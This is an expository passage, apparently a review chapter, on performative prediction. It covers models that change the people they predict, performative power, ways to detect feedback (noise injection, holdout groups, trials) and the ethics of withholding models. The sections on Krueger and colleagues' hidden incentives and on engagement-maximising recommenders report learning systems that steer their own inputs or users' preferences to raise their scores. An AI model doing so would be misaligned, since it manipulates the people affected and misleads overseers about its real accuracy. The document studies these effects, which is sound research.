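The left side is the error θ will have once it is in use. R(θ, φ) is its error under current conditions, which learning can reduce. The bracketed term is the change in error from altering the people θ describes, and it is negative when steering lowers the error. The equation is true by definition, but it shows that an operator can reduce error without learning more about anyone.

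In the earlier example with two equal groups, the stable model had an average squared error of 0.188. The model with exaggerated predictions has a higher error on the same data, 0.194, but once it is in use, its effect on the groups lowers that error by 0.011, to 0.183. An operator that tested new models only on stored data would reject the exaggerated one, while an operator that tested them on live users would prefer it and could easily mistake the gain for better knowledge of the groups.

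### Steering without a plan

A model can change people's behavior without anyone intending it. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of route recommendations, which alter traffic although nobody is trying to manipulate a measure. Ordinary retraining looks for the lowest error on current data, so the shift it causes may help or hurt the operator's score. The hypothetical lender whose prices raised one group's default rate from 6% to 12% made that group's defaults harder to predict. Even a perfectly calibrated prediction for the group has an average squared error of 0.056 at the lower rate and 0.106 at the higher one.

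An unplanned shift in who uses a system can also make the operator's model look better. Suppose a video app correctly predicts 90% of choices in one group of users and 60% in another. If the groups are equal in size, its overall accuracy is 75%. If poor recommendations then drive people away until the second group makes up a fifth of users, accuracy rises to 84% with no change to the model. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) studies populations in which the mix of groups depends on how accurately the model predicts each one.

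### Steering on purpose

Operators sometimes steer people on purpose. This can be benign, and a later section covers steering towards socially wanted ends, but it becomes a problem when the operator's aim is the score itself.

In *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, Shmueli and Tafti (2020) imagine a platform that hopes to sell driver risk scores to an insurer. The two companies agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the platform's app while driving. The platform predicts this for a sample of drivers, and the insurer will check the predictions a week later. During that week, the platform sends each driver more or fewer notifications to bring their app use closer to the prediction.

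Statisticians usually split expected squared error into noise, squared bias and the variance of the fitted model. Here bias is the true average minus the average prediction. Shmueli and Tafti show that with behaviour modification the expected error becomes

new noise + (average push + bias)² + model variance.

Suppose a group of drivers would average 4 minutes of app use per hour, the model predicts 6, and individual differences contribute a noise of 9 (all invented figures). Ignoring model variance, the error is 9 + (−2)² = 13. If notifications add 2 minutes of use per hour, the average matches the prediction and the error falls to 9. If they also make the drivers more alike, so that the noise falls to 4, the error falls to 4. The model's original prediction was wrong, but it now looks accurate because the notifications changed the drivers' behavior.

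The platform has created dangerous drivers, whom the insurer wanted to avoid. The scores will also be less accurate for everyone outside the sample, because the platform has not manipulated their behaviour. Shmueli and Tafti argue that the insurer's own randomised tests would probably not detect this, because random assignment spreads the manipulated drivers evenly across both groups. Their scenario is fictional, and they offer no evidence that any platform has done this.

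*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) describes another kind of deliberate steering, in which an institution discloses one model, people adapt to it, and the institution makes its predictions with a different one.

### When the training procedure rewards steering

Training can also produce steering that nobody asked for. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines "auto-induced distributional shift" as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a shift exists whenever the shift would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the learning algorithm would not learn to pursue it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know whether changing only the training method could reveal a hidden incentive.

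In one of two very small tests, a learner plays a game against its own past self, choosing in each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. Constant cooperation scores 0 per round, and constant defection scores −0.5. But the learner's training counts only the current round, so it should defect every time. Cooperation is a failure in this test because it means the learner is giving up points now to change its own future conditions.

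In the other test, the learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other in the next round. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to make its task easier later.

Learners with ordinary training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the reward was the same as before. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round were collecting the benefit when the procedure compared scores, so it copied them.

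Making each learner short-sighted is therefore not enough to prevent failures. Population-based training produced them even when it compared learners after every round, apparently because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed even without a population of learners. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, although it was also set to ignore future rewards.

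The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's investment goes to the next learner to arrive. It reduced failures to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, with some exceptions in small populations.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicts which type of article each visitor will click and puts that type at the top. Seeing a topic raises a visitor's interest in it, and visitors who dislike the top article become less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also sped up changes in the readership and in visitors' interests, and changed those interests more overall. Among models with accuracy above 60%, it caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. Below that level it caused less, so only fairly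 accurate models seem to have made use of their influence on visitors. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

Krueger and colleagues built the drift into their simulation, so their finding is only that the choice of training method increased it. This seems relevant to any company that runs several versions of a model on live users and keeps the one that scores best, because the company is also selecting by results. If each version keeps the same users for long enough, the winning version may score best partly because of how it affected them.

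### Recommenders that change what people like

A recommender trained to maximise engagement over months has a more direct incentive to steer people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Some tastes may be easier because the platform has more content for them or because people with strong tastes click more. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested the effects of this incentive on simulated users whose tastes respond to what they see.

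Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time, drove the users' preferences to a single spot. A recommender that optimised only for the next click pushed them the same way but less far, so removing the long-term incentive reduced the steering but did not end it.

Carroll and colleagues propose to estimate such shifts before release. They train a model on past sets of recommendations and users' choices from them, then use it to simulate how tastes would change under a new recommender. Their baseline is how tastes would drift under random recommendations, and they penalise recommenders that lead users far from it. On their measure, the short-sighted recommender scored 40% worse than the penalised one, and the reinforcement learner another 35% worse than that. The baseline is debatable, because random recommendations also influence people,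 and the penalty might prevent someone from developing a new taste they would be glad to have. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless shifts.

They also noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) has since reported better evidence from a field experiment on the social network X. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. According to Nature Asia's summary, they were also more likely to follow conservative activist accounts, and the algorithm showed more posts by activists and fewer by traditional news outlets.

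Moving people in the other direction, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. This may help explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects. If the algorithm's influence lasts after it is switched off, perhaps because people keep following the accounts they found through it, an experiment that only removes the algorithm will miss that influence.

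The result is also relevant to whether users can protect themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, show mathematically that people who know about the influence can prevent or limit a shift in their opinions by consuming less recommended content. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to recommenders that use social networks, and cites a psychological theory that opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. The X users showed little sign of returning to a baseline within seven weeks, although the experiment changed their feed rather than how much they read.

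The experiment is good evidence that a feed algorithm can change people. It does not establish whether X intended the political shift, whether training rewarded the shift because it raised engagement, or whether the shift was a side effect.

### How much could a firm change people?

An operator can gain from steering only if people respond to what it does. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turn this into a measure. A firm's performative power is the average change it could cause in a population through its most influential available action:

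P = the maximum, over available actions f, of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)) over all people u.

Here z(u) is the data describing person u now, z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f, and "dist" is a chosen measure of the distance between them. The investigator has to decide which people, actions and data to include. For a video platform, the people might be viewers, the actions might be changes to the ranking, and the distance might be the change in hours spent on one genre. The effect of any single action tested is a lower bound on P, since another action might have a larger effect.

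A firm's performative power, P, limits how much it can gain from steering people. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model fitted to current data has an error at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where L is how fast the loss can change as the data change. When P is near zero, a firm can do little better than learn about people as they are, much as a small farm has to accept the market price for its wheat. A firm with high P may be able to lower its error further by changing people.

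Monopoly raises performative power because people will go to more trouble to satisfy the only provider. Suppose half the applicants with a credit score of 600 would repay, and a bank wants to lend only to people at or above that level. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, and the loan is worth the effort of gaining up to 40 points. If the bank sets its cut-off at 600, everyone who starts at 560 or above will qualify. A bank that anticipates this sets the cut-off at 640, which only people who started at 600 or above will bother to reach, so it accepts exactly the applicants it wanted. But for someone who started at 600, the effort of gaining 40 points cancels out the whole benefit of the loan, without making her any more likely to repay.

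If another lender offers a loan that is nearly as good, applicants may be willing to raise their scores by only 10 points to get this bank's loan, so the bank can raise its cut-off only to 610. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, a firm's power is at most a fixed multiple of how much more its service is worth to people than their next best option. Personalised decisions increase that power because the firm can demand as much from each person as that person will accept.

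Competition between just two firms can reduce each one's power to zero. The proof assumes that their services are perfect substitutes, that people always pick the better offer, and that neither firm will accept a loss. Competition then pushes both cut-offs down to the lowest level the firms can afford, and a firm that raises its own cut-off loses its applicants. Real borrowers find it harder to compare offers and switch lenders, so real lenders probably keep some power.

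Predictions still influence people when firms compete. Hardt and colleagues also consider many firms that share the same objective and divide the population evenly. As the number of firms grows, each firm's power vanishes, but together they still shape the data, and the market approaches a stable point. If the firms colluded, they would regain the power of a monopoly.

### Rearranging search results

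A dispute over Google gave researchers a reason to measure performative power. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion because Google had moved rival comparison shopping services down its search results and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) estimated how many clicks such changes to search results redirect.

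The researchers could not alter Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly showed either the normal page or one of six altered versions, such as one with the first two results swapped or one with the advertisements and shopping boxes hidden. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for people to notice. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites visited.

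Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Nearly 99% were on Google. The top result received 43% of clicks when it kept its place and 24% when it swapped places with the second result, a 44% drop. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half.

The largest figure, 66%, is for two changes combined. It compares a result in first place on a page without advertisements or shopping boxes with the same result in second place on a page that has them. It covers only searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the total. These searches produced fewer than 2,000 clicks across all the arrangements, so the 44% is based on much more data.

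The participants were people whom the researchers knew or had contacted by email, not a random sample of search users. The Commission had reported a similar loss in the United Kingdom for a two-place drop, which makes the basic effect more credible. In every arrangement tested, the first result received the most clicks, so judging rankings by clicks alone would support several different ones. Clicks did contain some information about quality, since Google's preferred result received more clicks in first place than the other results did when placed there.

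Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then use the 66% to illustrate how much of a shopping site's traffic Google might control. They assume that 80% of the site's referrals come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. They also assume a 20% smaller effect in second place, and cautiously apply the smaller effect to both positions. The result is

0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30.

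So Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic if all these assumptions hold. Nobody observed a site losing that share. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is only illustrative. Using the 44% loss from a simple swap instead of the 66% would lower the estimate to about 20%.

Hardt and colleagues treat performative power as a potential for harm that may justify closer investigation. High performative power does not establish harm, because users might be better off if the demoted site was poor.

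### People who cannot leave

Performative power was designed for digital platforms, where people can usually switch to a competitor. A benefit claimant cannot take her claim to a rival welfare office, and a defendant cannot choose another court. The definition still applies because it only compares people's data under different actions and doesn't involve markets, but the results about competition carry over less well.

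A public agency resembles a monopoly in that people have no alternative to it, but its power over them is limited differently. The bank's applicants change their own scores, and they stop when the effort exceeds the value of the loan. A court can detain someone who has made no effort to improve their score and wants nothing from the court. The value of the service therefore doesn't limit how far the agency can change that person's life. The limit is set by the actions the agency can take, which depend on its legal powers, its budget and whether anyone can overturn its decisions.

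The average can also hide large effects on a few people. Suppose a welfare office uses a fraud model to stop payments to 500 of its 100,000 claimants. The average effect, measured as the share of claimants who lose their income, is only half a percentage point, even though 500 people lose all of it. An investigator could define the population more narrowly, or report the effect on the worst-affected people alongside the average.

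High performative power is also not in itself a cause for concern when an agency exists to change outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention an early warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin. If the system works, some students predicted to drop out should stay in school because of the warnings, making those predictions wrong. A school system with no power to change who drops out would have little use for the warnings.

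An agency usually has less reason than a platform to make its predictions more accurate by steering people, because it isn't paid by the click. But a contractor may have just as much reason if its renewal depends on how well its risk scores match outcomes. A model's accuracy can also improve because people leave, as the video app's users did. Captive subjects can't leave, but people eligible for a benefit can stop applying. If those the model predicts worst give up first, its accuracy will rise while the agency helps fewer of the people it was meant to serve.

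## How to detect feedback and measure its effects

A model's accuracy can rise because its operator has learned more about people, changed them, or lost the ones the model predicted badly, and the rise alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

Engineers have the same problem when they study a machine while a controller is running it. Suppose a thermostat holds a room at exactly 65°F all winter. The furnace burns hard on cold days and lightly on mild ones, while the room temperature never changes. An analyst who looked for a correlation between the furnace's output and the room temperature would find none, and might conclude that the furnace does nothing. To measure its effect, someone has to vary the furnace's output independently of the weather.

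A decision rule can hide its own effects in a similar way. Suppose a school has 100 pupils with poor attendance and 100 with good attendance. Its model predicts that 30% of the first group and 10% of the second will drop out, and the school tutors every pupil whose predicted risk is above 20%. That year, 15 of the tutored pupils and 10 of the others drop out. These figures are consistent with at least three explanations of how the tutoring affected dropout.

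| Effect of tutoring | Poor attenders who drop out with tutoring | Poor attenders who would drop out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the rate | 15 | 30 |
| None | 15 | 15 |
| Raises the rate | 15 | 10 |

The school's records contain only the middle column, which is the same in every row. A new model that predicts 15% for poor attenders fits the records perfectly whichever row is true. Comparing tutored with untutored pupils doesn't help, because all the poor attenders were tutored and nobody else was. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. The old prediction of 30% is some evidence for the first row, but only if nothing else about the school has changed since.

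### Predicting from predictions

The least intrusive remedy is to record each prediction and the action that followed, alongside the person's features and outcome. An analyst can then train a second model that takes the first model's prediction as one of its inputs. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when this works. The analyst wants to learn

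M(x, ŷ) = the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ.

With M in hand, she could test a new model before anyone used it, by putting its predictions into the formula.

Measuring feedback requires a record of the predictions, but that record is not enough. Suppose a lender sets interest rates by predicted default and has borrowers at three levels of debt. It predicts default rates of 4%, 8% and 12%, and exactly those shares default. One possible explanation is that each level of debt adds 4 percentage points to the default rate and the predictions have no influence. Another is that each level adds only 2 points and each predicted point adds half a point (feedback strength b = 0.5), so the top group defaults at 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12%. Both explanations fit all the lender's records and differ only in what would happen under a model it has not tried. If the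 lender halved its predictions, and its interest rates with them, the top group would still default at 12% under the first explanation but at 9% under the second.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that when a model always gives the same prediction for the same features, observational data cannot identify the effect of its predictions on outcomes without further assumptions. They then give three conditions under which the data can.

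One way to measure the effect of a prediction is to use randomness in the predictions, which an organisation may already add to protect privacy. If borrowers with the same debts received different predictions by chance, the difference in their outcomes shows the effect of the prediction. This comparison covers only predictions that the old system sometimes gave to people with those debts. Randomness in the decisions also works if the prediction affects people only through the decision and the lender records both the prediction and the decision.

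Another condition that makes feedback measurable is a model more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose the lender had predicted 4%, 6% and 12%, and that 4%, 7% and 12% of borrowers defaulted. If debt by itself raises default in equal steps, the unequal steps in the defaults must come from the predictions. The predictions rise by 2 points and then by 6, so the step grows by 4. Defaults rise by 3 points and then by 5, so the step grows by 2, and b is 2/4 = 0.5. This looks like the most fragile of the three conditions, because if heavy debt is disproportionately risky in itself, the same calculation will indicate feedback that doesn't exist.

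The third is a prediction that takes only a few values, such as "high" and "low". People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes there is probably due to the prediction. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It measures the effect near the cut-off, and an analyst can extend the result to everyone only by assuming that the effects of features and predictions add up. Liu and colleagues cite its use on Wisconsin's dropout warning system, where researchers found weak or no effects on students.

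Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on census data with simulated feedback. The second model stayed accurate when any one of the conditions held. When none held, including the prediction as an input made the second model worse at anticipating a new system. They still advise using the approach for small changes to the current model, because larger changes depend more on the assumptions.

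The organisation's costs are mainly storage and staff time, though people whose predictions it keeps lose a little privacy. The method assumes that predictions don't change people's features, so it would not suit a lender whose decisions alter next year's credit scores.

### Adding noise to the predictions

Operators can create the missing randomness themselves. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine that predicts whether a page is news. The model has learned that people often click on news pages. If the engine promotes pages with high scores, they get more clicks, which raise their next scores.

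The proposed test adds a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it, and keeps a record of that number. Nothing else in the world is related to the noise, so if later predictions vary with it, the earlier predictions must have caused the variation. The slope of the feedback is

covariance of the next prediction with the noise ÷ variance of the noise.

Replacing the next prediction with the outcome gives the feedback strength b. The operator doesn't need to know how the feedback travels, which is useful in a large company where many models use each other's outputs and nobody can list all the connections. Switching one model off to see what changes may also be impractical, because other software depends on it.

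The estimate is more precise when the noise is large compared with the natural variation. For a lender with 10,000 loans, a default rate of 10% and noise with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the standard error of b is about 0.3, which is too large to reliably distinguish a b of 0.5 from zero. Doubling the noise or quadrupling the number of loans would halve the standard error.

Wager and colleagues ran an offline pilot on a classifier that a search engine was using. They added artificial feedback to half of about 100,000 historical records, using rules such as raising a feature whenever the prediction was positive. They then added noise over five simulated periods. The estimate recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. The pilot shows that the method can find feedback of a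 realistic size, but it doesn't show whether this search engine had any.

Any harm from the noise falls on the people who receive the predictions. A search user who sees a slightly worse ranking loses almost nothing, but a borrower pays more for her loan if the noise raises her predicted risk. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random. Consent is also a problem, since *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes the operator as injecting the noise secretly.

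Adding noise to predictions also cannot measure the whole effect of having a model, because it only allows comparisons between slightly different predictions, never with no prediction. If doctors order more tests for everybody just because they have a risk score, this method will not detect it.

### How a successful warning makes danger look smaller

Hospitals use risk scores to decide who needs extra care, so they need to know what would happen without the model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) explains how ordinary retraining loses that information. One of its examples is a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission.

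Suppose 20% of patients on the drug have an emergency admission within a year, compared with 10% of similar patients not on it. The first model learns this difference, and its warnings lead doctors to take three-quarters of the patients off the drug. The hospital recorded prescriptions before the doctors acted, so its files still list all these patients as taking the drug. Their admission rate is now 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5%, so a model fitted to the new records estimates that the drug adds 2.5 percentage points of risk instead of 10. If that model replaces the first, doctors have less reason to stop the drug, even though patients who stay on it still face a 20% risk.

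The 12.5% accurately describes patients whose doctors had seen the old warning, but using it in place of that warning would be a mistake. Liley and colleagues compare this to giving up flu vaccination because few vaccinated people catch flu. They also show that a better method of fitting can appear to perform worse once interventions have changed the data, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

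In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated feedback from models that predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care, using data from 130,000 critical care admissions (reported in I.M. Matters, 2023). After a single retraining, a mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, which is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. Another mortality model lost 8% to 15% because it was built after the simulated hospital had started using a kidney model. When the hospital introduced both models together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

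These losses depend on assumptions about how often doctors follow a model and how well the treatment works. Hospitals rarely know either in advance. The finding that models interact may be more useful, since a hospital that records only one model's predictions could miss the cause of a change. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* therefore stresses the need to track the people affected by predictions.

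More recent evidence from real wards covers the first use of a model, not repeated updating. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 before-and-after comparison that indicated fewer deaths with a sepsis warning system. If the warnings caused the decrease, a model retrained on the later records would underestimate the danger to patients who received no warning.

### Keeping a holdout group

A hospital can avoid this bias by keeping a holdout group of patients whose doctors don't see the model's scores. They can still have every treatment. The hospital fits its next model only to these patients' records, so the model estimates risk under ordinary care. If the hospital chooses the group at random, it can also find out whether the scores improve outcomes by comparing the group with everyone else.

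Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute, because doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated. Often, those patients looked healthier than their scores implied.

The group must be large enough to produce a good model, but everyone in it goes without the model's help. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, treat the choice of size as a problem of minimising total harm. In a simple version, N is the number of patients and n the number held out. Each held-out patient suffers an extra harm c on average. The new model's errors harm each remaining patient by a/n, which shrinks as the model gets more data. When n is small compared with N, the total is roughly

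cn + aN/n,

which is lowest when n = √(aN/c). Quadrupling the population therefore only doubles the best size for the holdout group.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their full method to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assume 80,000 pregnancies a year and a model that the health service refits every five years, so there are 400,000 pregnancies between refits. One method gives a best holdout of 10,271 women, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. Another gives 13,313. Both are about 3% of the total, and the expected numbers of cases are almost identical, at 8,172 and 8,164. A health service that is unsure should choose the larger holdout, because a model fitted to too few records harms everyone who relies on it.

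The study's rounded rates imply about 20 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the 10,271 women in the holdout group, so that nearly 390,000 others can have a safer model. These figures are only illustrative, because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues had to use synthetic data to estimate how fast the model would improve with more records.

A holdout can also fail in practice. Doctors who see scores for most of their patients may learn which signs raise the risk score and apply that knowledge to the rest. Holding out whole clinics reduces this problem, but then patients' care depends on where they live. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) also considers asking for volunteers. Volunteers at least agree to lose the benefit of a score, but they differ from other patients, and a model fitted to them may be less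 accurate for groups who seldom volunteer.

### Randomising the introduction

An organisation that has not yet adopted a model can randomise who gets it first. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether judges saw a pretrial risk score, which was calculated for every case, over 30 months from 2017 to 2019. Liu and colleagues report that seeing the score barely affected judges' decisions overall and that defendants' later outcomes differed little. Judges who saw the score were more lenient towards women.

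If every place will eventually get the model, a stepped-wedge trial can randomise the order in which they adopt it. Places that are still waiting for it serve as the comparison for those that already have it. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial of this kind, which tested a model for emergency admissions in Welsh primary care.

A randomised trial measures the overall effect of using a model, which also depends on whether staff use the scores and whether the treatments work, so the trial alone can't show why a model failed. Trials cost money and take staff time, and people in the comparison group wait for any benefit. Detecting small effects requires many cases. In Dane County, the same judges handled cases with and without scores, so what they learned from one kind could have affected how they handled the other.

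A trial can measure the effects of decisions correctly and still miss the feedback loop. This can happen when data from both groups go into the same records used to train the next model, as in the Los Angeles policing trial. To measure the effect of retraining, an organisation would have to randomise whole districts and keep a separate model for each group, which takes longer and requires many districts.

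Comparing outcomes before and after a model is introduced is easier, but other things change in the same period. Liu and colleagues describe a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without a financial bond unless they gave a reason not to. Judges became more lenient, and white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Because the law made both changes at once, the comparison can't separate the effect of the information in the score from the effect of the instruction to release.

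The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends target trial emulation, a more disciplined way to use existing records. Researchers first write the protocol for the trial they would ideally run, including who is eligible, what staff do after an alert and when follow-up begins. They then reproduce that trial as closely as the records allow. This method does not require withholding a model from anyone, but it still needs comparable patients whom staff treated without one.

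### Is it wrong to withhold the model?

Doctors have a duty to use information that would help the patient in front of them. A holdout group seems to violate that duty, and choosing patients at random without their consent makes the objection stronger. In an ordinary drug trial, researchers can reply that nobody yet knows which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Chislett and colleagues argue that this reply works only when a model is new. Once a hospital has shown that the model helps, withholding it does harm, and if the hospital has shown that it doesn't help, there is no reason to use it.

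They defend holdouts because retraining without one can make the scores worse for everybody. They accept a holdout for a Scottish model that predicts emergency admissions over the coming year, because the danger is not immediate and family doctors have plenty of other information. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks hospital patients every 15 minutes, because a missed alert could kill someone within hours and patients that ill can't give meaningful consent.

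That argument holds only if the sepsis alerts help. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which the same model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Withholding an effective warning system could lead to deaths, but it's not clear that withholding this one would have, and its false alarms may have drawn staff away from other patients.

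The reply that a model's benefit is unknown therefore also applies to older models. A model that helped five years ago may not help now, because the patients, the treatments and the model itself have changed. That uncertainty justifies some kinds of comparison, but not all. For a sepsis alert, a hospital could test an updated model against the current one, so that no patient goes without warnings. This would show which model leads to better outcomes, but not the risk that patients would face without a model.

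## When observed outcomes are the right target

Trials and holdout groups measure how a model affects people, but they don't determine what the model should predict. Most models predict an observed outcome, which is the result recorded given the decisions made at the time. This is the best target for some decisions and a bad one for others, depending on what influenced the outcome.

### Inside a missed court date

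After an arrest in the United States, a judge may let the defendant wait for trial at home, provided she returns for every hearing. Suppose a court trains a model to predict who will fail to return, and the court's records show that one defendant missed a hearing in March.

Whether a defendant's record shows a missed court date depends partly on her circumstances. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, mention forgetfulness, confusion about the court system, and a lack of transport or childcare as reasons people miss court. The record also depends on how other people treated her, such as whether her employer gave her the morning off. Earlier policies matter too, since some courts send reminders and others don't. Finally, someone has to record the absence. A judge can respond with a bench warrant, which orders the defendant's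 arrest, or can accept an excuse such as Covid. If the model is trained on warrants, an excused absence looks the same as an appearance.

Other people have even more influence over the outcome if the model predicts whether someone will be jailed for missing court. Police rarely search for people with bench warrants. They usually arrest them at the next unrelated encounter, such as a traffic stop, and a judge then decides whether to jail them. Two people who missed the same hearing can end up with different records because one lives where police stop more cars.

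### The argument for predicting the record

The argument for predicting observed outcomes is that anyone can check them, that they keep the modeller's wishes out of the forecast, and that ignoring a real risk can hurt the people who face it. On this view, a model should describe the world as it is, and improving the world is up to whoever acts on the predictions.

Predictions of observed outcomes have the advantage that they can be checked. A lender that predicts a 12% default rate can count the defaults, but nobody can count the defaults that would have occurred in a fairer economy. However, the count can't show how much feedback contributed to the defaults. It would confirm the 12% even if the lender's own prices had caused half of them, as in the earlier retraining example.

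Keeping wishes out of a forecast also prevents some mistakes. If a school plans for the 5% dropout rate it hopes for when the real rate is 15%, it will hire too few tutors. But the records used to make forecasts already reflect earlier decision-makers' preferences, such as a bank manager's reluctance to lend on certain streets. The modeller also chooses which recorded quantity to predict, and that choice can matter more than any made in fitting the model.

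Hip and knee replacements provide good evidence for the third premise. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays for about 500,000 a year at roughly $15,000 each. Recovery is painful and can take months, so the operation makes sense only for someone who will live long enough to benefit from the new joint. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) fitted a model to 65,395 such patients and tested it on another 32,695. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% whom the model ranked as riskiest, 43.5% died in that period according to the paper's table, or 56% according to its text. By either figure, many of these patients spent their last months recovering from an operation that could not help them.

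Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated reallocating operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to eligible patients of middling risk who had not had surgery. This would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Nearly four people would wait for each futile operation avoided, so a 10% cut-off looks too broad. A cut-off at 1% or 2%, where more than 40% of patients die, is easier to defend.

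Feedback distorts this forecast little. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused. Most of the later deaths would probably have happened without a new joint too. Medicare also insures these patients whether or not they have surgery, so it would still learn when they died. But where earlier care has kept a real risk out of the records, as it did for pneumonia patients with asthma, a concern for real risk is a reason to avoid the observed outcome.

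### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg and colleagues explain when a forecast is enough by comparing two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds has to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and a policymaker facing a drought has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance. A forecast is enough for the umbrella decision, but the policymaker needs to know whether the dance causes rain.

Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which is how good the result is for the decision-maker. The effect of a little more of the action on the payoff is

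dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct value of the action. It depends on the outcome, since an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so estimating it requires a forecast of Y. The second term is the value of a change in the outcome multiplied by how much the action changes it, and estimating it requires causal evidence. The second term is zero for an umbrella, because umbrellas don't affect the weather, and the first is zero for a rain dance, which is worthless unless it brings rain. The decision-maker's wishes belong in π, so they can be kept out of the forecast of Y.

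The same data can be enough to forecast an outcome but not to decide whether to intervene. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues texted defendants to ask them to confirm they would come to court. Of those who confirmed, 2.9% received a warrant at their first hearing, compared with 16.8% of those who did not. A clerk can use these figures as they are to estimate how many people will come tomorrow. A court deciding whether to press more people to confirm can't rely on them, because the people who confirmed may be the ones who were going to come anyway.

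Planning hospital capacity is close to a pure umbrella decision. In an invented example, a hospital must decide in September how many beds to staff in January. Based on its records, it expects 120 patients a day, but its doctors believe only 90 would come if everyone had a warm home and a flu vaccination. The hospital should staff 120 beds, because staffing has no effect on who catches flu. If it staffed only 90, 30 people would be left without a bed, many of them from cold homes.

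Even here, the planner has to choose the right record. A ward with 100 beds never records more than 100 patients, however many people needed a bed, so the target should include those the hospital turned away. If doctors admit people more readily when beds are free, extra beds will also raise admissions a little. The forecast of 120 is not a reason to reject a vaccination campaign. The campaign is meant to change the number of patients, so the hospital would need to know its effect to decide on it.

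### Bail, and a reminder that costs 60 cents

Kleinberg and colleagues list bail among their prediction problems because whether a judge releases or detains a defendant depends on how likely the defendant is to commit a crime. But detention also changes the outcome, since a person in jail has little chance to commit a crime outside jail. The decision still resembles the umbrella decision in that the judge knows roughly how detention would change that risk, so the main unknown is what the defendant would do if released. Court records contain that information only for defendants whom judges did release.

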